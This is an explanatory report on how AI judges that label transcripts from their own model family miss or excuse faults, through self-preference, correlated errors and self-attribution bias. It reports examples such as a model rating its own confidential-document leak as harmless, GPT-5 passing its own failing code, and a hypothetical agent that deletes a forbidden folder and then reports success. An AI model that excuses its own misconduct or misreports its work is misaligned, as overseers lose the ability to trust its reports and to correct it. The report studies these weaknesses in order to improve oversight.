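# Shared blind spots when a language model labels transcripts from its own model family

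## What is a shared blind spot in model-written labels?

A shared blind spot is a trait or error in a language model's output that a related model, when labeling that output, misses more often than an unrelated model would. A large language model is a program, trained on text, that can converse, write code and operate software. Each conversation or task produces a transcript, which contains the messages, the commands the model sent to tools and, where available, its written reasoning. Developers can read only a small part of this material, so they ask a second language model, called the annotator or judge, whether the first one lied, flattered the user or cheated on the task. The annotator often comes from the same model family, meaning that one developer gave both models the same base model, training data or training methods. It may therefore be less able to catch faults that the two models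 share.

### From transcript to rate

In Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools in a test scenario, the target model responds, and a judge model reads the finished transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists 38 built-in traits for the judge to score, including sycophancy and awareness of being tested, and users can define their own. The judge scores each trait from 1 to 10 and writes a justification that cites particular messages in the transcript. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, also uses a judge, which Transluce's *Manage Rubrics* describes as a language model that evaluates agent runs against a written rubric.

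A cut-off turns the scores into a rate. Anthropic's Bloom, a companion tool that tests one behaviour at a time, counts every transcript that scores 7 or more out of 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a result from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), in which 43% of audit transcripts reached a cut-off of 6 for evaluation awareness. A little leniency can change the rate a lot or not at all, depending on how many scores it pushes below the cut-off. In Bloom, taking one point off a 7 removes the transcript from the count, while taking one point off a 9 has no effect.

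Other pipelines use yes-or-no labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model, during training, reasoned about what would grade its work. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given a description of this "grader awareness" and the full transcript, and the reported rate is the share of yes answers. Claude Opus 4.8 was instructed to ignore cases where the task prompt itself described the grading. An exclusion like this can change the rate considerably, even if what the annotator sees stays the same.

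### Why the annotator is often a relative

Developers use a model as the annotator because having people read every transcript would cost too much. For the same system card, Anthropic's staff read hundreds of transcripts by hand, while the assessment generated tens of thousands. Cost is also a reason to choose a closely related model, and the cheapest judge is the model that has just done the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who asks an agent the safety question as a follow-up in the same conversation can reuse computation the agent has already done. Sometimes the choice is only a default, as in an older version of Petri's code, where the judge was the task's own model unless the user named another (safety-research, *Scorers*).

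A developer can also use its own model to label confidential transcripts without exposing them to a competitor, which is an advantage even when the competitor's model would read them just as well. The transcripts that matter most to a developer include its staff's internal traffic and the episodes on which it trains new models. Anthropic ran Claude-based monitoring on both, and some of its audit sessions also contained copies of the company's own code.

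Few companies make a model strong enough to follow long agent runs and recognise subtle misconduct in them, which further limits the choice of annotator. The behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, which included about 4,100 sessions for each model tested, used the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, as the judge. Outside judges are practical when the transcripts are not sensitive. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used open-source test scenarios, and a Claude, a Gemini and a GPT model each scored every transcript.

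Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the tool independent of any AI laboratory. But users still choose the judge, and the sample commands in the current documentation use a Claude model.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

The rate an annotator reports depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that truly have the trait. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the trait that the annotator flags, and specificity is the share of transcripts without the trait that it leaves unflagged. Human judgement is the usual standard for whether a transcript truly has the trait. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that people either agree on each case or have a rule for settling disagreements.

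If $\theta$ is the prevalence, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the share of transcripts that the annotator flags is, on average,

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

The first term counts true cases caught and the second counts false alarms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the flagged share is a sound estimate of prevalence only when the judge is perfect. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's labels as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb.

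Missed cases and false alarms can also cancel out. If 4% of 10,000 transcripts have a trait, an annotator with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98% catches 200 of the 400 real cases and raises 192 false alarms. It reports a rate of 3.9%, which is almost exactly right, even though it missed half the cases and nearly half its flags are wrong. A plausible rate is therefore poor evidence that the annotator catches any particular kind of case. When a trait is rare, false alarms come from a much larger pool of transcripts than misses do, and Lee and colleagues show that a judge with any false alarms overstates the prevalence of a sufficiently rare trait.

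A blind spot is a loss of sensitivity confined to particular traits. Suppose an annotator catches 95% of cases for nine traits and 45% for a tenth, with equally many cases of each. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, which is high enough to hide the problem with the tenth trait. An annotator that catches 60% of cases for every trait is weak in general, which is a different problem and easier to notice.

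This report counts a blind spot as shared only if an unrelated annotator also does better on the same trait. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a weakness that doesn't meet this condition. Judges checking AI-written clinical notes were worse at noticing what a note left out than at checking what it contained, and a judge from a second family had the same asymmetry, so switching families would probably not fix it. To make this comparison, a different judge can rescore existing transcripts without repeating the audit, as Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains.

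The same guide advises users to look at differences between runs and put less weight on absolute scores, because judges are fairly consistent within one rubric. This is sensible as long as the judge's error rates are about the same for every model in the comparison, but a shared blind spot would make them differ. Suppose two models, one of them from the judge's family, both show a trait in 4% of transcripts. The judge detects half the cases in the related model, whose version of the trait resembles its own, and 80% in the unrelated model, with no false alarms. The measured rates are then 2.0% for the related model and 3.2% for the unrelated one, so the related model appears to show the trait more than a third less often even though the true rates are equal.

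### Two annotators that agree

Developers often check an annotator by running a second one and measuring how well the two agree. This check can reveal little. In an invented example, 400 of 10,000 transcripts have the trait. Two related annotators, A and B, each flag 200 of the 400, with 180 in common, and neither flags a transcript that lacks the trait.

| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
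| A flags | 180 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 9,780 |

They give the same label to 180 + 9,780 = 9,960 transcripts, or 99.6%. Most of that agreement comes free, since two annotators that each flag 2% of transcripts at random would nearly always agree on "no". Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between annotators, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce given how often each annotator says yes, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

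$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e = 0.02 \times 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.98 = 0.9608$, so $\kappa = (0.996 - 0.9608)/(1 - 0.9608) \approx 0.90$. A $\kappa$ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is almost perfect.

Together the annotators flagged 220 of the 400 cases. The other 180 are in the bottom right cell with 9,600 transcripts that really are clean, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two groups. Each annotator has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 50%, so both report a rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%. Kappa could not have detected this error because it measures how well the annotators agree with each other, not how accurate they are.

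High agreement can even be a bad sign. If both annotators still had 50% sensitivity but their misses were independent, they would have about 100 flags in common, and together they would catch about 300 cases and miss 100. This would be a better pair, but its kappa would be only 0.49. If B were instead replaced with an unrelated annotator that caught 320 of the 400 cases, including 190 of the 200 that A caught, the new annotator's kappa with A would be about 0.72. A developer who chose the second annotator for its agreement with A would keep B and reject the annotator that catches more cases.

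### Four explanations that often run together

Writers on model judges use several similar-sounding terms when discussing why two models from the same family would miss the same 180 transcripts, but the terms describe different things.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's isn't necessarily showing self-preference, because its answers may be better. Family preference is the same tendency toward the outputs of other models in the judge's family. In both cases the score depends on whose output it is, which can be tested by checking whether the judge gives equal scores to outputs of equal quality by different authors.

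Correlated errors can occur without favouritism. Two models trained on similar data can get the same fact wrong or miss the same kind of bug, and the judge would also miss that mistake in a transcript from an unrelated model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, gives the example of a GPT-based judge that scores a GPT model's clinical text highly despite errors that models in that family tend not to recognise. To test for correlated errors, researchers can have a different judge label the same transcript.

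Self-attribution bias is narrower than any of these. It means rating an identical action more favourably when the conversation's layout implies that the judge took it. Khullar and colleagues, who named the effect, placed the same action either in a user's message in a fresh conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. The implication has to come from the layout. When they used the fresh-conversation format and stated who had written the code, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten.

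Anthropic ran a related test for preference toward a model's own family. It had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it in some cases that Claude had produced them and in others that another company's model had. The grades were 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient under the Claude label, which is a tiny family preference triggered by the label. The test cannot measure correlated errors, because a judge that fails to see a fault will miss it under both labels.

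Any of the four could lower sensitivity, and they need different fixes. Moving the transcript into a fresh conversation addresses self-attribution. Hiding the author's name may reduce preference, at least when the judge can't recognise the style. Neither reduces correlated errors, which require a reader that makes different mistakes.

### Missing and normalising

An annotator can fail to flag a trait because it misses the trait or because it normalises it, meaning that it detects the behaviour but judges it acceptable. Suppose an agent is told to leave a folder alone, deletes it anyway and reports a successful clean-up. An annotator that misses the problem writes that the agent tidied the project. One that normalises it writes that the agent deleted the folder, which was reasonable because the files looked unused. Both annotators answer "no" when asked whether the trait is present, so the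 two errors reduce sensitivity equally.

The rationale is the natural place to look for the difference, but the judge may not have written one. According to Meridian Labs, Petri's judge justifies only scores above 1, so the lowest score comes with no explanation. A normalised act might still appear in the judge's general summary or its list of notable moments.

A stricter definition can correct an annotator that noticed the deletion and excused it, but will probably do little for one that didn't notice it. Normalising is not always an error. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a Claude grader and a GPT-5 grader applied the same written definition of even-handedness but appeared to weight its parts differently, with Claude putting more emphasis on whether paired answers had comparable substance and presentation. When a definition leaves that much room, an apparent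 blind spot may be a reasonable reading, and someone has to decide what counts as the trait before anyone can compute a sensitivity for it.

Khullar and colleagues provide the clearest hint of normalising. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action in a fresh conversation, and at 0 when the action appeared to be its own. Ignorance can't explain the 0, because the same model had recognised the danger in the fresh conversation. The model seems to have excused its own action, though the score alone can't rule out that it never considered the leak in the second case.

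## How can favouritism be told apart from a correct judgement of quality?

Researchers noticed self-preference soon after they began using language models as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped make the practice standard, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that some judges raised their own win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model's answers win. They called this self-enhancement bias.

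A high win rate doesn't prove bias, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and suggested that judges favour text that is familiar to them. But that explanation is needed only if a judge prefers its own answers more than their quality justifies.

### Tasks with checkable answers

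*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks whose answers a program can check: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short coding tasks (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families served as judges, and each compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

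The two main measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct:

$$\text{legitimate} = \frac{\text{own answer chosen and correct}}{\text{own answer chosen}}, \qquad \text{harmful} = \frac{\text{own answer chosen but wrong}}{\text{own answer wrong}}.$$

When the largest models chose their own answers, they were usually right to do so. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B was right in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

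The legitimate and harmful shares can both be high because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 180 of 200 pairs. The judge chooses its own answer in 175 of those pairs, and also in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong. The legitimate share is the fraction of its 191 self-choices that are correct, which is 175 out of 191, or 92%. The harmful share is the fraction of the 20 pairs with a wrong answer of its own in which it still chooses that answer, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The judge's overall accuracy is about 90%, which doesn't show that it catches only 4 of its 20 mistakes.

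However, the harmful share doesn't show that authorship matters. A model that has misread a problem may accept any answer that follows from the same misreading, whoever wrote it. One of the two answers in this experiment always came from the judge, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of a shared misreading.

### Subtracting a gold judgment

Most of what a judge reads has no answer key. For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared the judge's verdicts with those of outside models. They treat the score that a judge gives a response as the response's true quality plus a bias. Let $\delta$ be the difference in quality between the judge's response and its rival's, and let $b$ be the extra credit that the judge gives itself. The judge then prefers its own response with probability $\sigma(\delta+b)$, where the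 function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the average gap over all prompts $x$:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\right].$$

Favouritism is measured here as the win rate that a judge gives itself minus the win rate that three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) give it by combined vote. The comparison used 500 prompts each from datasets of general instructions, translation and truthfulness questions.

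Subtracting the win rate given by outside models from the one a model gives itself can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when outside models gave them 54.5%. A comparison with only the Llama model's judgement, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, would suggest self-preference.

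The gold judgments also come from models, and Chen, Wang and colleagues checked them against people on 100 prompts. The same model's win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, but the model and human judgments agreed on only 74 of the 100 cases. Chance would produce about 54% agreement at those win rates, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.43. The gold judgments are therefore better suited to comparing averages than to deciding whether a particular verdict was fair.

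A more serious weakness is that an incompetent judge can look biased. A judge that guesses picks each side about half the time. If its own answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, its DBG score is 40 points, even though it has no preference. This matters for one of the study's main conclusions, that larger models show less self-preference. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14B version had 2.1.

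### Comparing one bad answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for weak judging. They count as self-preference only the extra probability that a judge votes for its own inferior answer, compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model. For a question $x$ on which judge $J$ did badly, they find another model $K$ that also did badly. The judge then compares each of the two bad answers with the same better answer from a reference model $R$. Let $p_{\text{own}}$ be the probability that $J$ votes for its own bad answer over the better one, and $p_{\text{other}}$ the probability that it votes for $K$'s bad answer over the better one. The bias on that question is

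$$\text{excess}(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - p_{\text{other}}(x).$$

A judge that merely finds the question confusing should do equally badly in both comparisons, and the difference should be about zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including both described above. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The table shows some of the variation around that average. The first two columns of figures give the judge's average probability of voting for the worse answer, and the middle column was calculated by subtraction.

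| Judge and task | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

The first row explains the high DBG score of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Roytburg and colleagues reused the responses released by Chen, Wang and colleagues, with the same opponent. The small model's votes were close to random, whoever had written the bad answer. Qwen judges with 3 billion parameters or fewer showed no excess on AlpacaEval, the dataset of general instructions. The excess rose from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion. Once the analysis allowed for guessing, the larger Qwen models were more biased than the smaller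 ones.

Judges that prefer other models' bad answers to their own pull up the 89.6% average, because the control removes more than 100% of their apparent bias. Strong models also make few mistakes to study, so some of the findings that lost significance may be real. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 but narrowly missed significance, with 29 wrong answers.

The strongest evidence of favouritism in the study comes from a stricter version of the control, which used only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight judges had no excess. A judge that simply believed the wrong answer would have accepted it from either author, so something about their own text seems to have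 influenced the three large models' judgements.

### Yes-or-no criteria

An annotator usually reads one transcript and answers a yes-or-no question rather than choosing between two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a format much closer to the annotator's task. Twelve models judged outputs from all twelve against individual criteria. On IFEval, a criterion is an instruction such as "no commas", and on LiveCodeBench, it is whether code passes a particular test. Programs determined the true answer for both.

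Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of criteria failed by model $G$'s outputs that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. The measure of self-preference is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}.$$

A judge that is equally lenient toward everyone has a ratio of 1.

GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio. Its own code failed 337 tests, and as judge it marked 128 of them (38%) as passed. For code from unrelated models, it marked an average of 1.9% of failed tests as passed, a ratio of about 20. Its sensitivity to failed tests was therefore about 98% on unrelated models' code and 62% on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and Qwen3-235B showed no self-preference on this task. On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount.

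GPT-5 is also the best programmer of the twelve, so the bugs that remain in its code may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues found some support for this. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in solutions that the judges as a group assessed inaccurately, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model. When they compared only solutions of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and fell to 0 in the easiest, where it passed none of its own failures. In another check, limited to tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code.

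Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but neither check proves favouritism. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the code and misreads it again when judging, it will pass its own faulty program and may still catch the other model's bug. That would be a blind spot without any favouritism, and we can't tell the two apart from the ratio. In either case, a developer who relies on the labels won't be alerted to the bug.

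The same study included HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark on which many criteria are matters of opinion. It used the majority vote of five models, one from each family, as a stand-in for the correct verdict. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models' failures, and it gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100. The Llama judges graded their own responses more harshly than those of other models. Some HealthBench criteria describe something undesirable, as most behaviour labels do. Self-preference was only slightly stronger on these criteria, with the odds of an undeserved favourable verdict rising by a further 8%.

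Pairwise comparisons on IFEval produced much more self-preference than yes-or-no criteria did, so the pairwise studies probably overstate how much favouritism to expect from an annotator. Taking a majority vote of five judges from different families also reduced self-preference, and the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from about 20 to about 4.

### Answers of equal quality

Another way to remove quality from the comparison is to use answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts, and two outside models scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. The bias of model $i$ is

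$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is how often the model picks its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders. The baseline $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ is how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers.

Of the seventeen models with a significant bias, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.23.

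It is doubtful that the paired answers were equal. The two outside models differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point margin. However, human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline is also limited because it counts each answer in an outside pair as the designated one in turn, so it measures how firmly a judge chooses but not which style it prefers. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 dislikes a style that its own answers happen to have, it will be scored as biased against itself.

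In Pombal and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also nearly twice as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The two results are compatible because the equal-quality pairs mostly measure stylistic preference, while the coding tests measure missed errors. The coding result is more relevant to labelling transcripts, so a low or negative $\beta$ is little reassurance for that task.

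Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having judges pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models, but more than half of that improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict is a less certain remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it lowered the harmful share on MATH500 and MMLU for every model they tested. But Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for weak judging, found that reasoning lowered the excess for some judges and raised it for others. In Pombal and colleagues' IFEval test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate when it reasoned, but its self-preference ratio rose from about 1.0 to 1.6. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that reasoning removed fewer of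 its errors about its own outputs than about other models'.

### Why errors on hard questions still matter

Even if most measured self-preference is ordinary error on hard questions, as sceptics argue, the judge could still be a poor annotator. Gemma-2-27B showed almost no favouritism on MMLU, yet it gave another model's wrong answer a 42% chance of beating the correct one. The control subtracts this 42% because it isn't self-preference, but a developer measuring how many mistakes the judge misses has to count it.

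Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks tested. If the same holds from question to question, a model will judge worst on the questions it would have answered wrongly. When it labels its own transcripts, its judgement will then be least reliable on the ones most likely to contain a mistake.

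In an invented example, an agent completes 1,000 tasks and makes 80 mistakes, 60 of them on the 100 hardest tasks. The annotator catches 50% of mistakes on the hard tasks and 95% on the rest. It finds 30 of the 60 and 19 of the other 20, so its sensitivity is 61%. If the developer had tested the annotator by planting mistakes evenly across all 1,000 tasks, the measured sensitivity would have been about 90%. This example involves no favouritism, and an equally capable annotator from another family would do better only if it found different tasks hard.

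This argument works best for mistakes of competence, such as a wrong calculation or a bug that the agent reports as fixed. It is weaker for misconduct, which a model may have no difficulty recognising. Difficulty can't explain, for example, why Claude Opus 4 sometimes excused the document leak in Khullar and colleagues' simulated office only when the leak appeared to be its own.

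## Does favouritism extend from one model to its whole family?

Many judges seem to go easier on other models from their own family, by an amount that varies a lot with the family and the task. This matters because the annotator is often a different model from the same family as the one under study, as when Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 to judge Claude Mythos 5.1. If judges favoured only their own outputs, labels like these wouldn't be affected.

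### Comparing judges with human raters

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated self-preference and family preference separately. They collected 5,364 answers that nine models had given to 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models then rated the same answers as judges. The analysis is a regression that predicts the rating $\tilde S$ that judge $j$ gives an answer:

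$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon.$$

Here $S$ is the average human rating of the answer. The term $\delta_j$ measures how lenient judge $j$ is compared with people, $\beta_j$ measures how closely it follows their ratings, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for the quality being rated. Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma_j$ is the extra credit judge $j$ gives its own answers, and $\lambda_F$ is the extra credit judges in family $F$ give to other models in the family, compared with unrelated answers that people rated equally highly.

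Claude and GPT judges favoured their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, most of all on faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to its source material). The effects were small in absolute terms. Average ratings mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, the top of the scale, and the self-preference of the strongest judges was around 0.02. But when all the models score so highly, a difference of 0.02 can change their ranking.

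The estimates depend on how well the human ratings capture quality. Agreement among the three annotators averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. If Claude's answers had a merit that the annotators missed, a Claude judge that rewarded it would look biased toward its family. To check this, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with those of judges from one family at a time, leaving out that family's own answers and judgements. The Claude and GPT family preferences remained substantial. They also persisted after adjustments for answer length and after the weakest models' answers were removed.

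However, the answers and ratings date from November 2024, and the strongest judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations behind current models.

### Why comparing along a judge's row goes wrong

Average quality can be removed from the comparison without human ratings, which are expensive. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one judge and one answer to each of 194 prompts. Every judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). Awuni and colleagues report that no judge scored its own output, so any favouritism would be toward the family.

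They averaged the two verdicts on each pair. An answer that won in both orders scored 1, and an answer that won in only one order scored 0.5. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$. These values form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family of answers. One answer's gain is always the other's loss, so every judge's row averages 0.5, and each entry can be split into

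$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}.$$

Here $b_c$ is the strength of family $c$'s answers as judged by the whole panel, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support judge $j$ gives them. The $b$ terms sum to zero across families, and the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero along every row and every column.

The obvious test for family preference asks whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. For family $f$, that means comparing entries along one row:

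$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff}).$$

The strength term $b_f$ is still in the result. The other three families' strengths sum to $-b_f$, so subtracting their average makes the problem slightly worse. A judge from a strong family will seem biased even if it scores every answer exactly as the other judges do.

The alternative is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge, which means comparing entries down one column:

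$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}.$$

Every entry in the column contains the same $b_f$, so it cancels, leaving the extra support that family $f$'s judge gives its own family's answers. Awuni and colleagues call this extra support the lift.

The two methods give very different results for the same judgements. The last column of the table below was calculated from the first, using the fact that each judge's row averages 50%.

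| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Lift (points) | Row comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, but the row comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the row comparison mostly measured that difference. Its results correlated at 0.95 with the families' ability, estimated from all the comparisons together. With the answers held fixed, all four lifts were positive and statistically significant. They ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7.

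The lift slightly overstates how far a judge is from neutral, because it compares a judge that favours a family with three judges that favour its rivals. On average, judges gave answers from their own family 55.1% support, so a typical judge was about 5 points from an even split.

### Better judgement or familiar text?

A lift shows that judges disagree, but not which judge is right. A Qwen judge might favour Qwen's answers because they have merits that the other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues therefore had people compare 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. The team excluded a third annotator under criteria it had set in advance, and the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. All four judges had also given verdicts on 248 of those 266 pairs.

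A regression on those pairs estimated how much being from the judge's family raised an answer's log-odds of winning. The coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdict in the regression and 0.382 with it. Quality doesn't seem to explain the favouritism, since if it did, adding the human verdict should have lowered the coefficient.

However, the check is weaker than it looks. The human verdict on a pair is the same whichever model judges it, so it can't explain why a Qwen judge and a Yi judge disagree about that pair. The balanced design had already removed the effect of average quality, and adding a useful predictor to this type of regression normally raises the coefficient slightly. A more informative test would check whether the extra votes that judges give to models in their own family go to answers that people considered worse.

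Familiarity is a better candidate because it differs from judge to judge. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), so text it can predict well has a high likelihood. Awuni and colleagues measured the likelihood each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for other answers, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

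They then added to the full regression how much more likely the judge found one answer than the other. The family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, this would lower the relative's chance of winning from 57% to 53%. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

Familiarity may not cause 61% of the favouritism. Models in a family write alike, but they probably also have similar standards for a good answer. Even if those shared standards caused all the favouritism, likelihood would still predict the verdicts, because it is such a good indicator of which models belong to the family. An experiment could separate the effects of familiarity and shared standards by making answers more or less predictable without changing their quality.

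### How far the paired comparisons can be trusted

The judges were also unreliable in a more basic way, since swapping the order of the answers reversed their verdict in 55% of pairs. A judge that picked its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, would reverse itself in $2p(1-p)$ of pairs, which is never more than half. The Gemma judge reversed itself in 79% of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that picks whichever answer comes first 88% of the time.

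A reversed pair counts as a tie, so it can't show any family preference the judge may have. When Awuni and colleagues kept only pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift rose to 21 points. That isn't a better estimate, because the Qwen judge is overrepresented among those pairs. The lift was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

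This may also not be purely a family effect. Each family had a larger and a smaller model, and the paper doesn't state which of them wrote the answers, so either the larger or the smaller judges may have been reading their own. Still, the lift was positive with judges of both sizes. The headline results come from the larger judges, while the smaller ones showed an average lift of 4.6 points in compressed form and 6.6 points at full precision on a third of the prompts.

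All these models are small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and the task was to choose between two chat answers in English. A model that labels agent transcripts is usually far stronger and is doing a different task.

### Newer models and looser families

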